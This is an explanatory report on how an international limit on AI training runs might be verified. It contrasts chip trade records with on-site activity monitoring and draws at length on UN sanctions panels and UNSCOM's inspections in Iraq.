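# Monitoring trade and monitoring activity to verify limits on AI training

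## What shipment records and training activity can each reveal

A limit on AI training is a promise not to carry out certain computations, usually those above a given size. Verification means checking whether the parties keep that promise. The United Nations has long checked whether states and companies obey bans on selling arms and other goods, mostly through trade monitoring, which means examining records of the goods, technology and payments that pass between parties. This method only partly applies to AI, because people carry out a training run inside a building, possibly with equipment they bought legally.

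Suppose a country has accepted a ban on training runs above some size. A company there buys 10,000 AI chips for a new data centre and states, truthfully, that it will use them to serve business customers. It does so for a year, then takes the customers' work off most of the machines and uses them for a three-month training run that breaks the ban. The invoice, customs declaration and bank transfer still accurately record a lawful purchase. No chips have moved, so there is no new trade record for an investigator to find.

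### Chips, data centres and training runs

Current AI models consist mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program combines with an input to produce an output. To set the weights during training, the program produces outputs for a batch of examples, measures how far off they are, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, images or other data. This whole computation is called a training run, and it gives the developer a file of weights. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

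Training and inference both use AI chips, processors that perform many multiplications and additions at once. A data centre houses the chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months, and they constantly exchange intermediate results. Inference is easier to split into many small, largely independent jobs. Most AI chips can do either kind of work, though, and an operator can switch between them with software.

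The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and the total follows from four factors:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × fraction of that peak achieved × running time in seconds

The H100, a chip that the US company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. If the company in the example runs 10,000 of them at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), it performs roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The purchase papers give the number of chips and, through the model name, their peak speed. The operator decides after delivery how much of that speed to use and for how long. Even the total number of operations would not show that the company had trained a model, since the same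 chips could perform a similar number in 90 days of serving customers.

Computing power is easier to check than the model itself. Present techniques for understanding the inside of a model are too weak to prove much about it to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state the UN's own position. The most capable models need huge amounts of computing power for training, and by the Board's account the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware sits in large installations, which are harder to overlook than data or algorithms. Chips cannot be copied like files, so a government can withhold them, and anyone with access can count them. Supply is also concentrated, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

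These are good reasons to think monitors could find and count the hardware, but weaker reasons to think anyone could tell what a particular set of chips did last month.

### What states have agreed

The ban in the example is hypothetical. As of late November 2026, no published international agreement prohibits a training run of any size.

There is some pressure to develop the means to enforce a limit on AI training. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

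Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

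The United States and China do not seem close to a shared limit on AI training. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not say what they are, so it would be unwise to assume they include a training limit. On the same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

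### What a panel of experts works from

If states agreed on a ceiling for AI training and wanted the UN to monitor it, the obvious model would be the panel of experts, a small investigative team that reports to a Security Council sanctions committee. The panel for Yemen had four members until the Council asked for six on 12 November 2026, as Xinhua reported in *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026).

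The Libya panel shows what such a team may do. The Council last renewed its mandate on 14 April 2026, in Resolution 2819, extending it to 15 August 2027. *Handvest van de Verenigde Naties* (2026), in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad), prints the resolution's English text. The panel covers measures that include an arms embargo, an asset freeze and a ban on illicit oil exports, and it works from information that others choose to send it. The resolution urges all states, UN bodies and "other interested parties" to supply any information they have, especially on breaches.

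Other paragraphs call for more specific information. States are to report to the committee on how they apply the asset freeze, and a Libyan government official is to name ships that carry illicit oil. The Council also encourages banks to tell their home governments about attempts to route oil payments around the official accounts. The resolution does not list the documents that the panel should collect. In practice, panels build their cases from customs declarations, cargo papers, ship-tracking data, serial numbers on recovered weapons, and answers to written questions sent to manufacturers, shippers and banks.

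The panel has no general right to enter a facility. Resolution 2819 "calls upon" all parties and states to give it access to the "persons, documents and sites" it considers relevant. In Council resolutions, "decides" normally creates an obligation, while "urges" and "calls upon" normally do not. The resolution uses "decides" for the length of the mandate and the deadlines for reports. The experts therefore generally need permission from the people who control a weapons store to visit it.

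The strongest power of physical inspection in the Libyan sanctions regime covers cargo and belongs to states. Separate resolutions authorise states to inspect ships on the high seas travelling to or from Libya, provided that the inspecting state first makes a good-faith effort to get the flag state's consent. No equivalent power covers buildings. The Security Council can grant much stronger rights, as it did to the inspectors it sent into Iraq in the 1990s, but an ordinary panel does not have them.

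Even when it is used to enforce an embargo, trade monitoring depends on the honesty of whoever controls the supply chain. Resolution 2819 repeats the panel's finding that the embargo "remains ineffective where Member States control the logistics flow and supply chains". Trade monitoring would have the same weakness in verifying a training limit if a government made its own AI chips or imported them through its own agencies.

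AI chips are also dual-use items, meaning goods with both permitted and prohibited uses. The Yemen panel already has to deal with such goods. UN monitors have found that the Houthis, the armed movement under sanctions there, maintain their arsenal partly by diverting commercially available parts, as Arab News reported in *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production*. In *Resolution 2801* (2025), the UN Security Council asked the panel to report on dual-use components and precursor chemicals that might reach the people and groups on its sanctions list. A year later, the Council announced that it intended to decide by 11 January 2027 what states must do about specified items, based on a list from the panel.

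Listing more parts makes sense when the Council has already named the forbidden customer. A delivery of drone parts to the Houthis is suspect whatever their stated purpose, so a longer list catches more deliveries. Under a training limit, no customer is forbidden. The buyer is an ordinary company, and nearly everything it does with the chips is lawful. Listing more items does not help catch a breach, because the same company commits it by using the same chips for prohibited training.

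### Four questions about the chips

To establish that someone has broken a training limit, an investigator has to answer four questions that are easy to confuse.

1. Who holds the chips? Shipment records are at their best here. An invoice and a customs declaration name a seller, a buyer and a recipient, and they give the quantity and type of goods. The answer is good for the day of delivery. The recipient may resell or lease the chips afterwards, or may be a front for another firm. Chips that a domestic factory sells to a domestic data centre leave no customs record in the first place.
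2. Where are they? The papers give a delivery address, again for one day. A server rack fits on a lorry.
3. Who uses them? Sometimes an export file contains a statement about the end user, which is the buyer's description of what will happen later. If the data centre rents out its capacity, the real user connects over a network and may be in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points to this as a way round checks that rely on the location of hardware or on tracing shipments.
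4. What do they compute? Shipping documents contain nothing on this, beyond whatever purpose the buyer declared.

In the opening example, the company still holds the chips and has not moved them, so the records correctly show who has them and where they are. But the company now uses the chips itself, whereas its customers used them before, and the chips run a different computation. An investigator with perfect trade data, including every invoice and payment in the world, would miss both changes.

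Shipment records are more useful against a party that has to buy chips to break the limit. A laboratory that owns 1,000 H100s would need about 900 days at the same 40 per cent of peak speed to match the run in the example. To finish in three months, it would have to buy thousands more, and a purchase that large may well leave records. The usefulness of trade monitoring therefore depends a good deal on how many chips a party already had when the limit began, which records of new shipments do not include.

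Activity monitoring checks compliance by observing what people do at a facility, so it directly addresses how chips are used and what they compute. A data centre produces plenty of evidence of its work. Its scheduling software can log which customer's job ran on which chips and for how long. Its electricity consumption and the traffic between its chips vary with the load. Its staff also know roughly what jobs it is running.

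The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that verifiers could confirm the amount of computing power, its location, and its division between training and inference, either today or in the near future. But between rivals who do not trust each other, it says, the hardware and software would first need better protection against tampering, and several parties would have to audit them for hidden back doors. An operator who breaks a limit has a reason to edit the logs, so a log that only the operator has handled is about as reliable as the buyer's statement in the export file.

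On-site monitoring also covers only the sites that monitors know about and can enter. A meter in a declared data centre cannot detect chips in an undeclared one, so purchase and shipping records may be an investigator's first evidence of those chips.

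## How import records exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme

The best evidence that purchase records can reveal a hidden activity comes from Iraq. In April 1995, UN inspectors reported that Iraq had bought far more growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq had denied for four years ever having a biological weapons programme, but it admitted to one less than three months after the report.

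### UNSCOM and its powers

The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in April 1991 through Resolution 687. The resolution set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War and required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. UNSCOM had to find all of this and destroy it or make it harmless, while the International Atomic Energy Agency led the work on nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where, according to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a digest of UN reports by the Federation of American Scientists.

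Unlike an ordinary panel of experts, UNSCOM could send inspectors to any site in Iraq, declared or not, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. The inspectors could also take documents and samples, interview staff and photograph the country from the air. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, called this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever carried out in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Iraq accepted the terms only under heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action.

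### Growth medium for 195 years

Iraq maintained that its military had done only basic biological research, with ten staff. UNSCOM set out the evidence against this in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), which went to the Security Council in April.

In 1988 an Iraqi state import agency bought nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium. Iraq said the order was for the Ministry of Health, because hospital laboratories use medium to grow bacteria from patients' samples and identify infections. But by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year between 1987 and 1994:

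39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years. In five years the hospitals would have used 1,000 kg at most, leaving about 38,000 kg past its guarantee date. UNSCOM described Iraq's figures for hospital use as imprecise and changing, but even if the hospitals had used ten times as much, the order would have lasted them almost 20 years.

The packaging was wrong for hospitals too. Medium deteriorates quickly once opened, so hospitals normally get it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. This order came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Eight of the smallest drums would have held a year's supply for all the country's hospitals. The agency had also bought only a few of the types of medium that hospitals need, and not the ones they use most.

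Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. Other purchases made that hard to believe, because Iraq had bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and UNSCOM found evidence of further supplies in large packages. The Ministry of Health also kept buying small amounts through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two media only months after the state agency had bought 2.25 tonnes of the same two, which would be odd if the larger order had belonged to the ministry.

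### The missing 17 tonnes

An oversized purchase casts doubt on the buyer's stated purpose, but it does not show that anyone used the goods for something else. All the drums might still have been sitting in a warehouse. To find out, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, which compares what a party acquired with what it has used, destroyed or still holds:

unexplained amount = amount acquired − documented use and destruction − remaining stock

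Tucker reports that UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers how much growth medium Iraq had imported in 1988. The suppliers also helped UNSCOM's analysts establish which types Iraq had bought. Measuring the remaining stock required inspectors on the ground, who found about 22 tonnes unused at several sites, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. That left 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Even if the hospitals had taken their full 200 kg a year from this order from 1988 to 1994, they would have used only 1.4 tonnes.

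Iraq said it had sent the 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that riots after the Gulf War had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork. On this account, some of Iraq's hospitals received enough medium within a year to meet national demand for 85 years. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. The government had also not sent replacements to the hospitals that lost theirs, although it still had plenty in good condition. Iraq produced documents as proof of the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

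A material balance can show that a quantity is missing, but not whether someone used it, lost it, threw it away or hid it. UNSCOM therefore concluded only that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought the unexplained items, and used some of them, to make agents for biological weapons. It needed other evidence to reach a firmer conclusion.

### From the records to the people and the plant

Some of that evidence also came from trade. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq with proof, Iraq admitted that the same state agency had bought four machines in 1989 that could fill containers, including munitions, with bacteria. It said the machines were for a pesticide project, which it had never declared, and that bombing had destroyed them, although it had earlier said it lost no equipment at that site. A potential supplier confirmed that the agency had tried to order strains of anthrax bacteria known to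 suit weapons, but Iraq flatly denied this as well.

UNSCOM attempted the material balance as part of a review in autumn 1994. FAS reports that the review strengthened suspicions about Al Hakam, a plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad that grew microbes in large tanks called fermenters. Iraq said the plant made animal feed. Inspectors then visited sites and interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. From December, a team based in Baghdad also audited ten priority sites and checked the records of organisations that imported and maintained biological equipment.

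The interviewers kept returning to contradictions between what Iraqi officials said and what suppliers had reported. Iraq's own account also had gaps. Its staff list, for example, included senior officials and technicians but no middle managers, which suggested that Iraq was hiding people. Tucker writes that UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians in a programme that had supposedly employed ten.

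Import records were useful because they let inspectors ask precise questions. An official can deny that a weapons programme exists without explaining anything, but to account for 17 tonnes of growth medium he has to name places, dates and recipients that inspectors can check.

### What inspectors had missed on site

UN inspectors had already visited Al Hakam in 1991. CBW Events' *October 2016 selections* (2016), part of a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, reports that a team inspected ten sites that September and October and found no biological weapons. The team described Al Hakam as an early-stage plant for making protein, mainly for animal feed.

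They still had some suspicions and recommended that UNSCOM keep monitoring the plant. They also agreed that Iraq's programme would logically have included a production site and that they might not have found it yet, although the plant they had visited was that site.

Tucker says that many inspectors later ruled out weapons work at Al Hakam because it lacked the safety measures they expected. They assumed that Iraq would protect its workers as a Western plant would. At another site, Salman Pak, Iraq tore down several buildings two weeks before the first biological inspection and covered the ground with fresh earth. Tucker concludes that access to sites is "necessary but not sufficient" for obtaining evidence of a breach.

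Trade documents could also mislead investigators. When Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, it falsified the end-user certificate, which states who will use the equipment, by naming a different site.

Other equipment reached the plant without crossing a border. Iraq later said that it had moved fermenters to Al Hakam from veterinary laboratories inside the country. It had also ordered a larger fermenter from abroad but did not get the export licence, according to the United Nations' next *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (October 1995). The refusal may have slowed the programme but did not stop production, because Iraq already owned suitable equipment.

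### How far the records forced the admission

UNSCOM put its conclusions to Iraq in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. On 1 July Iraq admitted running an offensive programme and making biological agents, but it still denied putting them into weapons. It disclosed much more in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had made two weeks earlier and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later UNSCOM obtained a large cache of hidden documents. In October UNSCOM told the Security Council that it still did not think Iraq's account was complete or correct.

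The import records were only partly responsible for this. Iraq wanted the Council to lift the economic sanctions in force since 1990, and in late May its deputy prime minister told UNSCOM that Iraq would address the biological question if the prospects for ending the sanctions looked good. The records mattered because they kept up that pressure. In Tucker's account, UNSCOM's detective work persuaded the Council to maintain the sanctions when France and Russia wanted to lift them. He also suggests that the exposure of official lies may have contributed to Kamel's defection, though this is harder to establish. Without the sanctions, Iraq could probably have left the 17 tonnes unexplained for much longer.

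Even after the admission, UNSCOM never completed the material balance. It strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for production and growth medium to make the missing 17 tonnes look accounted for. Material balances are generally vulnerable to this, because a party that knows what total the inspectors expect can invent entries to match it. UNSCOM checked the figures by estimating how much agent Iraq could have made from the medium it had consumed, and separately from the capacity of its equipment. In October 1996 it reported that both estimates were far above the declared amounts (United Nations, 1996). In January 1999 it told the Council that it could not present a material balance for the biological programme (United Nations, 1999).

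The opposite mistake is to treat everything unexplained as a weapon that still exists. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a US research group, reviewed the inspectors' final reports in 2003 and found that about 2,160 kg of growth medium remained unverified. After the invasion that year, US-led search teams found no stockpile of biological weapons in Iraq. The import records had correctly pointed to Iraq's weapons work before 1991, but they were a poor guide to what it still had in 2003.

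### Why the comparison worked

The case depended on several features of growth medium and of Iraq's position.

First, lawful demand was small and easy to estimate. If Iraqi industry had used 40 tonnes of medium a year, the 1988 order would have looked routine. The medium's limited shelf life also ruled out the innocent explanation that a ministry was stockpiling enough for decades.

The goods also came from abroad through a few suppliers, so UNSCOM could check Iraq's account against the suppliers' records, which Iraq could not alter. This worked only where the suppliers' governments cooperated. In the chemical field, some governments did not answer UNSCOM's requests, and in January 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for replies about Iraq's foreign purchases.

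UNSCOM also had plenty of time. It was investigating a 1988 purchase six or seven years later. By Iraq's account, production had ended in early 1991. The delay was acceptable because UNSCOM needed to establish what Iraq had made so that it could destroy whatever remained. Inspectors who want to stop a three-month training run would need an answer much sooner.

The most important difference between growth medium and AI chips is that growing bacteria uses up the medium, leaving less in stock than the purchase records would imply. Chips are still in their racks after a prohibited training run, so an inspector who compared purchases with stock would find every chip accounted for.

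## Iraq's export-import mechanism and inspections of dual-use sites

Like AI chips, Iraq's fermenters, chemical reactors and machine tools could be used again after a job was done, so counting them could not show whether Iraq had resumed making weapons. UNSCOM therefore planned to track each sensitive item from the moment Iraq tried to buy it, and it monitored the sites where such items were kept.

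### Resolutions 715 and 1051

The Security Council approved UNSCOM's monitoring plan for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons in Resolution 715 on 11 October 1991, along with a parallel plan for nuclear weapons by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The UN called the resulting system ongoing monitoring and verification. It consisted of inspections, inventories and sensors at Iraqi sites with dual-use equipment, and would run until the Council decided to stop it.

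Resolution 715 also called for a way to monitor other countries' future sales to Iraq. This was not urgent in 1991, because sanctions imposed the previous year still banned most trade. But if the Council ever lifted them, companies could again legally sell Iraq machinery equally suited to making vaccines or weapons.

Iraq did not accept the resolution until 26 November 1993. Before then, it made none of the declarations the plans required and obstructed anything it regarded as monitoring. The United Nations counted 44 UNSCOM inspections in the 30 months before Iraq accepted and 29 in the ten months after. All but five of those 29 were to set up the monitoring system.

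The import side took even longer. In May 1994, UNSCOM sent a proposal to the sanctions committee, the group of Council members that oversaw the trade ban. The members wanted a more detailed list of goods, since an exporter cannot report "dual-use equipment" without knowing which pumps and tanks count. Iraq also asked for more detail. Export-control experts met three times to work on the scheme, and UNSCOM and the IAEA finished the new lists in March 1995.

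The Council finally approved the export-import mechanism in Resolution 1051, on 27 March 1996. The resolution obliged all states to report, whereas the Libya resolution only urges them to supply information. Iraq had to start within 60 days, and other states once the UN Secretary-General and the head of the IAEA were satisfied that governments were ready. According to a UN press release on the meeting, *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996), Russia voted in favour but said that the mechanism did not set a precedent.

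### One fermenter, from order to place of use

Suppose the Council has lifted the sanctions and a vaccine plant near Baghdad wants to buy a fermenter from a European manufacturer. The United Nations' *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995), which the Council approved in Resolution 1051, contains the rules for such a sale.

1. Iraq fills in a form as early in the deal as it can and hands it to UNSCOM's monitoring centre in Baghdad. The centre forwards the form to New York, where a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA gives the transaction a unique number. Iraq passes this number to the manufacturer, so that the unit can match later papers even if buyer and seller describe the fermenter differently.
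2. The manufacturer's government sends the joint unit its own form before the fermenter leaves. It names the supplier, describes the item, and gives the expected shipping date and the end user or recipient. Each government decides for itself how to get this information from its companies, for example by requiring a licence.
3. The joint unit enters both forms in a database. Specialists from UNSCOM and the IAEA consider what the fermenter could be used for and compare the forms with what inspectors already know. Once the goods have left, the supplier's government reports the export.
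4. When the fermenter arrives, Iraq reports this too. Inspectors can check the machine against its papers and attach a tag. Copies of the papers travel with it to the plant, while Iraq keeps full files, including the contract and letters of credit, at the border and at a government office.
5. At the plant, inspectors add the fermenter to the site's inventory. They then keep track of it until it wears out or Iraq disposes of it, and Iraq has to tell them if it moves the machine elsewhere.

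Iraq and the supplier's government therefore each report a sale twice, once before shipment and once after. If the supplier's government reports an export that Iraq has not, inspectors know what to look for and where it was supposed to go.

The joint unit did not approve sales. The mechanism was "not a regime for international licensing", and UNSCOM and the IAEA could refuse only a few specified items that needed prior consent. Governments could still block exports under their own laws. The mechanism gave inspectors advance notice, which was useful only if they could go and look. The United Nations document therefore states that unrestricted inspections throughout Iraq must back up the mechanism, and notes that no other export or import control came with such inspection rights.

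Inspections also made the penalty for not reporting credible. If inspectors found a fermenter that Iraq should have declared but had not, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a prohibited purpose, and it could be destroyed without proof of how it had been used. This rule did not address the misuse of fermenters that Iraq had properly declared. A training limit could include a similar rule, under which having unregistered chips would be a breach whatever they were used to compute.

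### What the import data were for

The rules list five uses for the data. Reports of refused exports could point to prohibited work, since they showed what Iraq had tried to get. Inspectors could tag equipment as it arrived, check where imported goods had gone, learn of new facilities that needed monitoring, and spot imports out of proportion to Iraq's lawful needs.

Most of these uses help inspectors decide where to go and work out what they should find there. The comparison with lawful needs is closest to the reasoning that exposed the growth medium, and the rules set out a procedure for it. If Iraq bought too much of something, or something too sophisticated for its permitted industries, UNSCOM or the IAEA would first ask it to stop. The joint unit would then write to all states recommending that they sign no new contracts for the item. If necessary, UNSCOM or the IAEA would talk privately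 to governments whose companies still had deliveries to make. This procedure was much faster than reconstructing a purchase six years later, but a supplier's government could ignore the recommendation.

The drafters also expected Iraq to buy goods through third countries. A company might ship a fermenter to a neighbouring state without naming Iraq as the destination, and customs officers there would normally treat it as goods in transit, which are not imports. The rules therefore required the transit country to tell the joint unit if it learned that the goods were now going to Iraq. The same applied to goods in bonded warehouses, where traders can store imports before paying duty. But governments had to report only once they learned of the new destination, so a smuggler could avoid a report by keeping it secret.

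UNSCOM's studies suggested there would be at most 2,000 shipments of dual-use goods in a normal year, or five or six a day. Customs experts and data-entry clerks could handle the forms for that many shipments, and inspectors could look into a good share of them. The number was small partly because the system covered one country with a modest industrial base.

### How UNSCOM watched the sites

Monitoring inside Iraq began before the import mechanism existed. It started at each site with a baseline inspection, in which specialists established what equipment was there, what it could do and whether the site needed monitoring. They recommended which items to tag and where to put sensors. Each inspection led to a site protocol, a file with everything a later team would need, including the site's relevant dealings with other organisations. Iraq also had to declare its dual-use activities and equipment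 every six months, and inspectors could compare these declarations with the protocols.

UNSCOM had to monitor a wide range of biological sites, including hospital and university laboratories, vaccine plants, breweries and distilleries, because all of them may have equipment for growing or handling microbes. It also monitored crop sprayers, which can spread bacteria as well as pesticide. The United Nations figures below show the system's rough extent by April 1995, except that the numbers of missile and chemical sites are from October 1994.

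| Field | Sites | Cameras | Visits by resident teams since autumn 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | about 30 | 41 at 15 sites | 178 |
| Chemicals | about 50 | 30 at 6 sites | 70 |
| Biology | about 80 | 24 at 5 sites and locations | 51 |

Sixteen of the 24 cameras at biological sites were at Al Hakam, the supposed animal-feed plant. UNSCOM had therefore concentrated its cameras at the right site three months before Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme, but at most one biological site in sixteen had a camera. At the others, inspectors had to rely on visits, records, interviews and samples.

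A typical camera system had an on-site recorder, a transmitter that sent pictures to Baghdad, and backup parts. Some cameras started when a sensor detected activity. UNSCOM pointed the cameras at equipment essential to a prohibited weapon, such as the machines that mix missile propellant. It installed automatic air samplers at eight chemical sites, and its laboratory in Baghdad could detect some substances at a few parts per billion. U-2 high-altitude aircraft had flown 243 missions by April 1995, and a team based in Baghdad had flown another 550. These flights covered new sites as well as those already under monitoring.

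The Baghdad centre had about 80 staff. UNSCOM expected to spend $25 million in 1995, but that April it was still $13 million short. The commission had no secure long-term funding and depended on contributions from governments, many of which also lent it staff and equipment.

### Checking missiles that Iraq could keep

Verifying the limit on the range of Iraq's missiles was quite like verifying a limit on training size. Iraq was allowed to have missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, but not to modify them to fly further. UNSCOM tagged more than 1,300 missiles in June 1994, then inspected a random 10 per cent of them three times a year for signs of modification.

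This was a cheap way to catch a large breach. If Iraq had modified a single missile, the chance of finding it in one inspection would have been 10 per cent, and about 27 per cent over a year. With 20 modified missiles, the chance that at least one would turn up in a single inspection rises to

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the changes stay visible and that Iraq cannot swap missiles before an inspection. UNSCOM found no modified missiles in its checks through 1995.

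However, UNSCOM was looking only at missiles it had chosen to tag. Iraq later admitted that after 1991 it had secretly worked on turning the Volga, an anti-aircraft missile called the SA-2 in the West, into a weapon against ground targets with a range of over 100 kilometres. The range was permitted, but Iraq should have declared the work. UNSCOM then decided to tag every Volga missile in the country as well, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

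Inspectors who sampled AI chips in this way could confirm only that the chips were still in the right building, because a training run does not modify them in any way an inspector could find.

### Dividing the work between imports and sites

UNSCOM could not watch everything equally closely, so it divided the work according to what Iraq could already do. Site inspectors were to focus on the technologies and production methods Iraq had mastered, because Iraq could use them again without buying anything. Import monitors were to focus on what Iraq still needed from abroad to restart a weapons programme.

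For example, Iraq had welding and heavy-engineering plants that could make some of the vessels and pipes for a chemical factory, but it could not make the corrosion-resistant alloys these parts required. Inspectors had reason to visit those plants, while import data could reveal purchases of the alloys. If Iraq learned to make the alloys, import monitoring would be much less useful for this equipment, and UNSCOM would have to monitor the alloy plant instead.

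UNSCOM had to know how far Iraq had got in order to divide the work sensibly, and with missiles this was surprisingly hard to find out. Until August 1995, Iraq concealed that it had built engines for long-range missiles and tested them about 20 times. Iraq said it had later destroyed the engine parts and production equipment and buried nine lorryloads at a site near Tikrit.

UNSCOM dug up the site in September 1997. Everything it recovered fitted into one 12-ton vehicle and accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the major engine components that Iraq said it had destroyed there. Iraq then said that it had secretly dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them down to hide how much progress it had made. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) notes that Iraq had supplied no documents to support this. UNSCOM therefore could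 not be sure whether to look for engines mainly at the border or in Iraqi workshops.

### Incomplete declarations

The monitoring system was most effective when Iraq declared its equipment fully, which Iraq often failed to do. In biology, Iraq made declarations that contradicted each other and the inspectors' findings, and moved equipment between inspections without telling anyone. UNSCOM responded with more inspections, but these took so many people that it could carry them out at only a few sites. In April 1995, UNSCOM said it could not be certain that its biological monitoring covered every relevant site.

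Iraq became more open after Hussein Kamel defected that August, but the United Nations reported in April 1996 that the chemical team was still finding undeclared dual-use equipment. At biological sites, Iraqi staff had removed or broken tags and seals, and some sites had not sent their monthly reports. UNSCOM described this as negligence and worried that it would get worse. Broken seals are hard to interpret because carelessness and deliberate concealment can leave the same damage.

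Iraq had also not passed a law criminalizing the prohibited activities, although the monitoring plan had required one since 1991. UNSCOM wanted the law to protect Iraqis who helped inspectors. Without it, an employee who reported an undeclared machine had no legal protection from government retaliation.

Despite these failures, declarations had some use, because even a false inventory gave inspectors a specific claim to test. Every undeclared machine they found cast doubt on the rest of the list, but they usually had to visit the building to find it.

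### Buying around the rules

Before the Gulf War, Iraq had become very good at hiding the purpose of its purchases. More than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items for its chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990, according to *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a review by UNMOVIC, the UN body that succeeded UNSCOM. Only some of the suppliers knew how Iraq would use the goods.

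When exporting countries began to require licences in the 1980s, Iraq put more companies between itself and the manufacturers. An Iraqi agency placed an order under cover of a civilian industry, such as oil refining. Brokers in third countries supplied false certificates naming an end user outside Iraq, and a foreign trading company bought the goods. Freight firms moved them through several countries to one of Iraq's neighbours, where an Iraqi shipping company collected them. Iraq obtained over 1,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons this way. Sometimes it paid cash to avoid leaving a paper trail.

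Iraq kept using such methods under sanctions and after UNSCOM began monitoring its missile sites. In July 1995 it received guidance parts that UNSCOM thought belonged in missiles with ranges of thousands of kilometres. More parts were waiting in a customs-free port in Jordan. In December Iraq publicly denied having bought them, but its own investigation then confirmed that Iraqi authorities and missile plants had been involved through a middleman. In what seems to be the same case, UNMOVIC later reported that the middleman had opened an office and several bank accounts abroad, and that a transit country had intercepted one of his shipments and given the UN parts from earlier ones.

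The export-import mechanism began operating the following year. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any import it declared up to 1998 in prohibited weapons programs, but this is limited evidence that the mechanism worked, since Iraq had little reason to declare goods it meant to misuse. The mechanism also never had to handle the ordinary, open trade for which the UN had designed it, because sanctions stayed in force and the sanctions committee still had to decide on each request to sell Iraq a listed item.

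Inspectors at Iraqi sites noticed dual-use goods that should have gone through the mechanism but had not. Iraq said its factories had bought them on the "local market" from private Iraqi traders. The factories could therefore say they had imported nothing, although someone had evidently brought the goods into the country. Inspectors found this gap in the import data because they were at the sites where the goods ended up.

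### Losing access

All of this required Iraq to let the inspectors in. In March 1996 a team of 44 went to search for hidden weapons and documents, and Iraq delayed the team's entry five times, once for more than 17 hours, which was long enough to remove a few boxes of papers or a missile guidance unit. The team found nothing prohibited. UNSCOM said that it would normally have taken this as a sign that nothing had been there, but that the delays had made the result much less reliable.

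In autumn 1997 Iraq expelled the American inspectors, and UNSCOM temporarily withdrew its staff to Bahrain. They returned on 21 November after Russia negotiated an agreement, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. A UN letter that December explained that UNSCOM then had to work out what Iraq had done in the meantime, including whether it had removed dual-use equipment or used it for prohibited work (United Nations 1997, in French). Although an investigator who loses a shipping record can ask the seller for another copy, nobody can go back and film a factory during the weeks when the inspectors were away.

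On 16 December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its staff again, just before the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq. UNSCOM never resumed work there, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until UNMOVIC's teams arrived in November 2002.

The years in between are the closest thing to a test of import monitoring without inspections. Supplier governments continued to report their exports to Iraq. Iraq continued to prepare its own notifications but did not send them until shortly before the inspectors returned.

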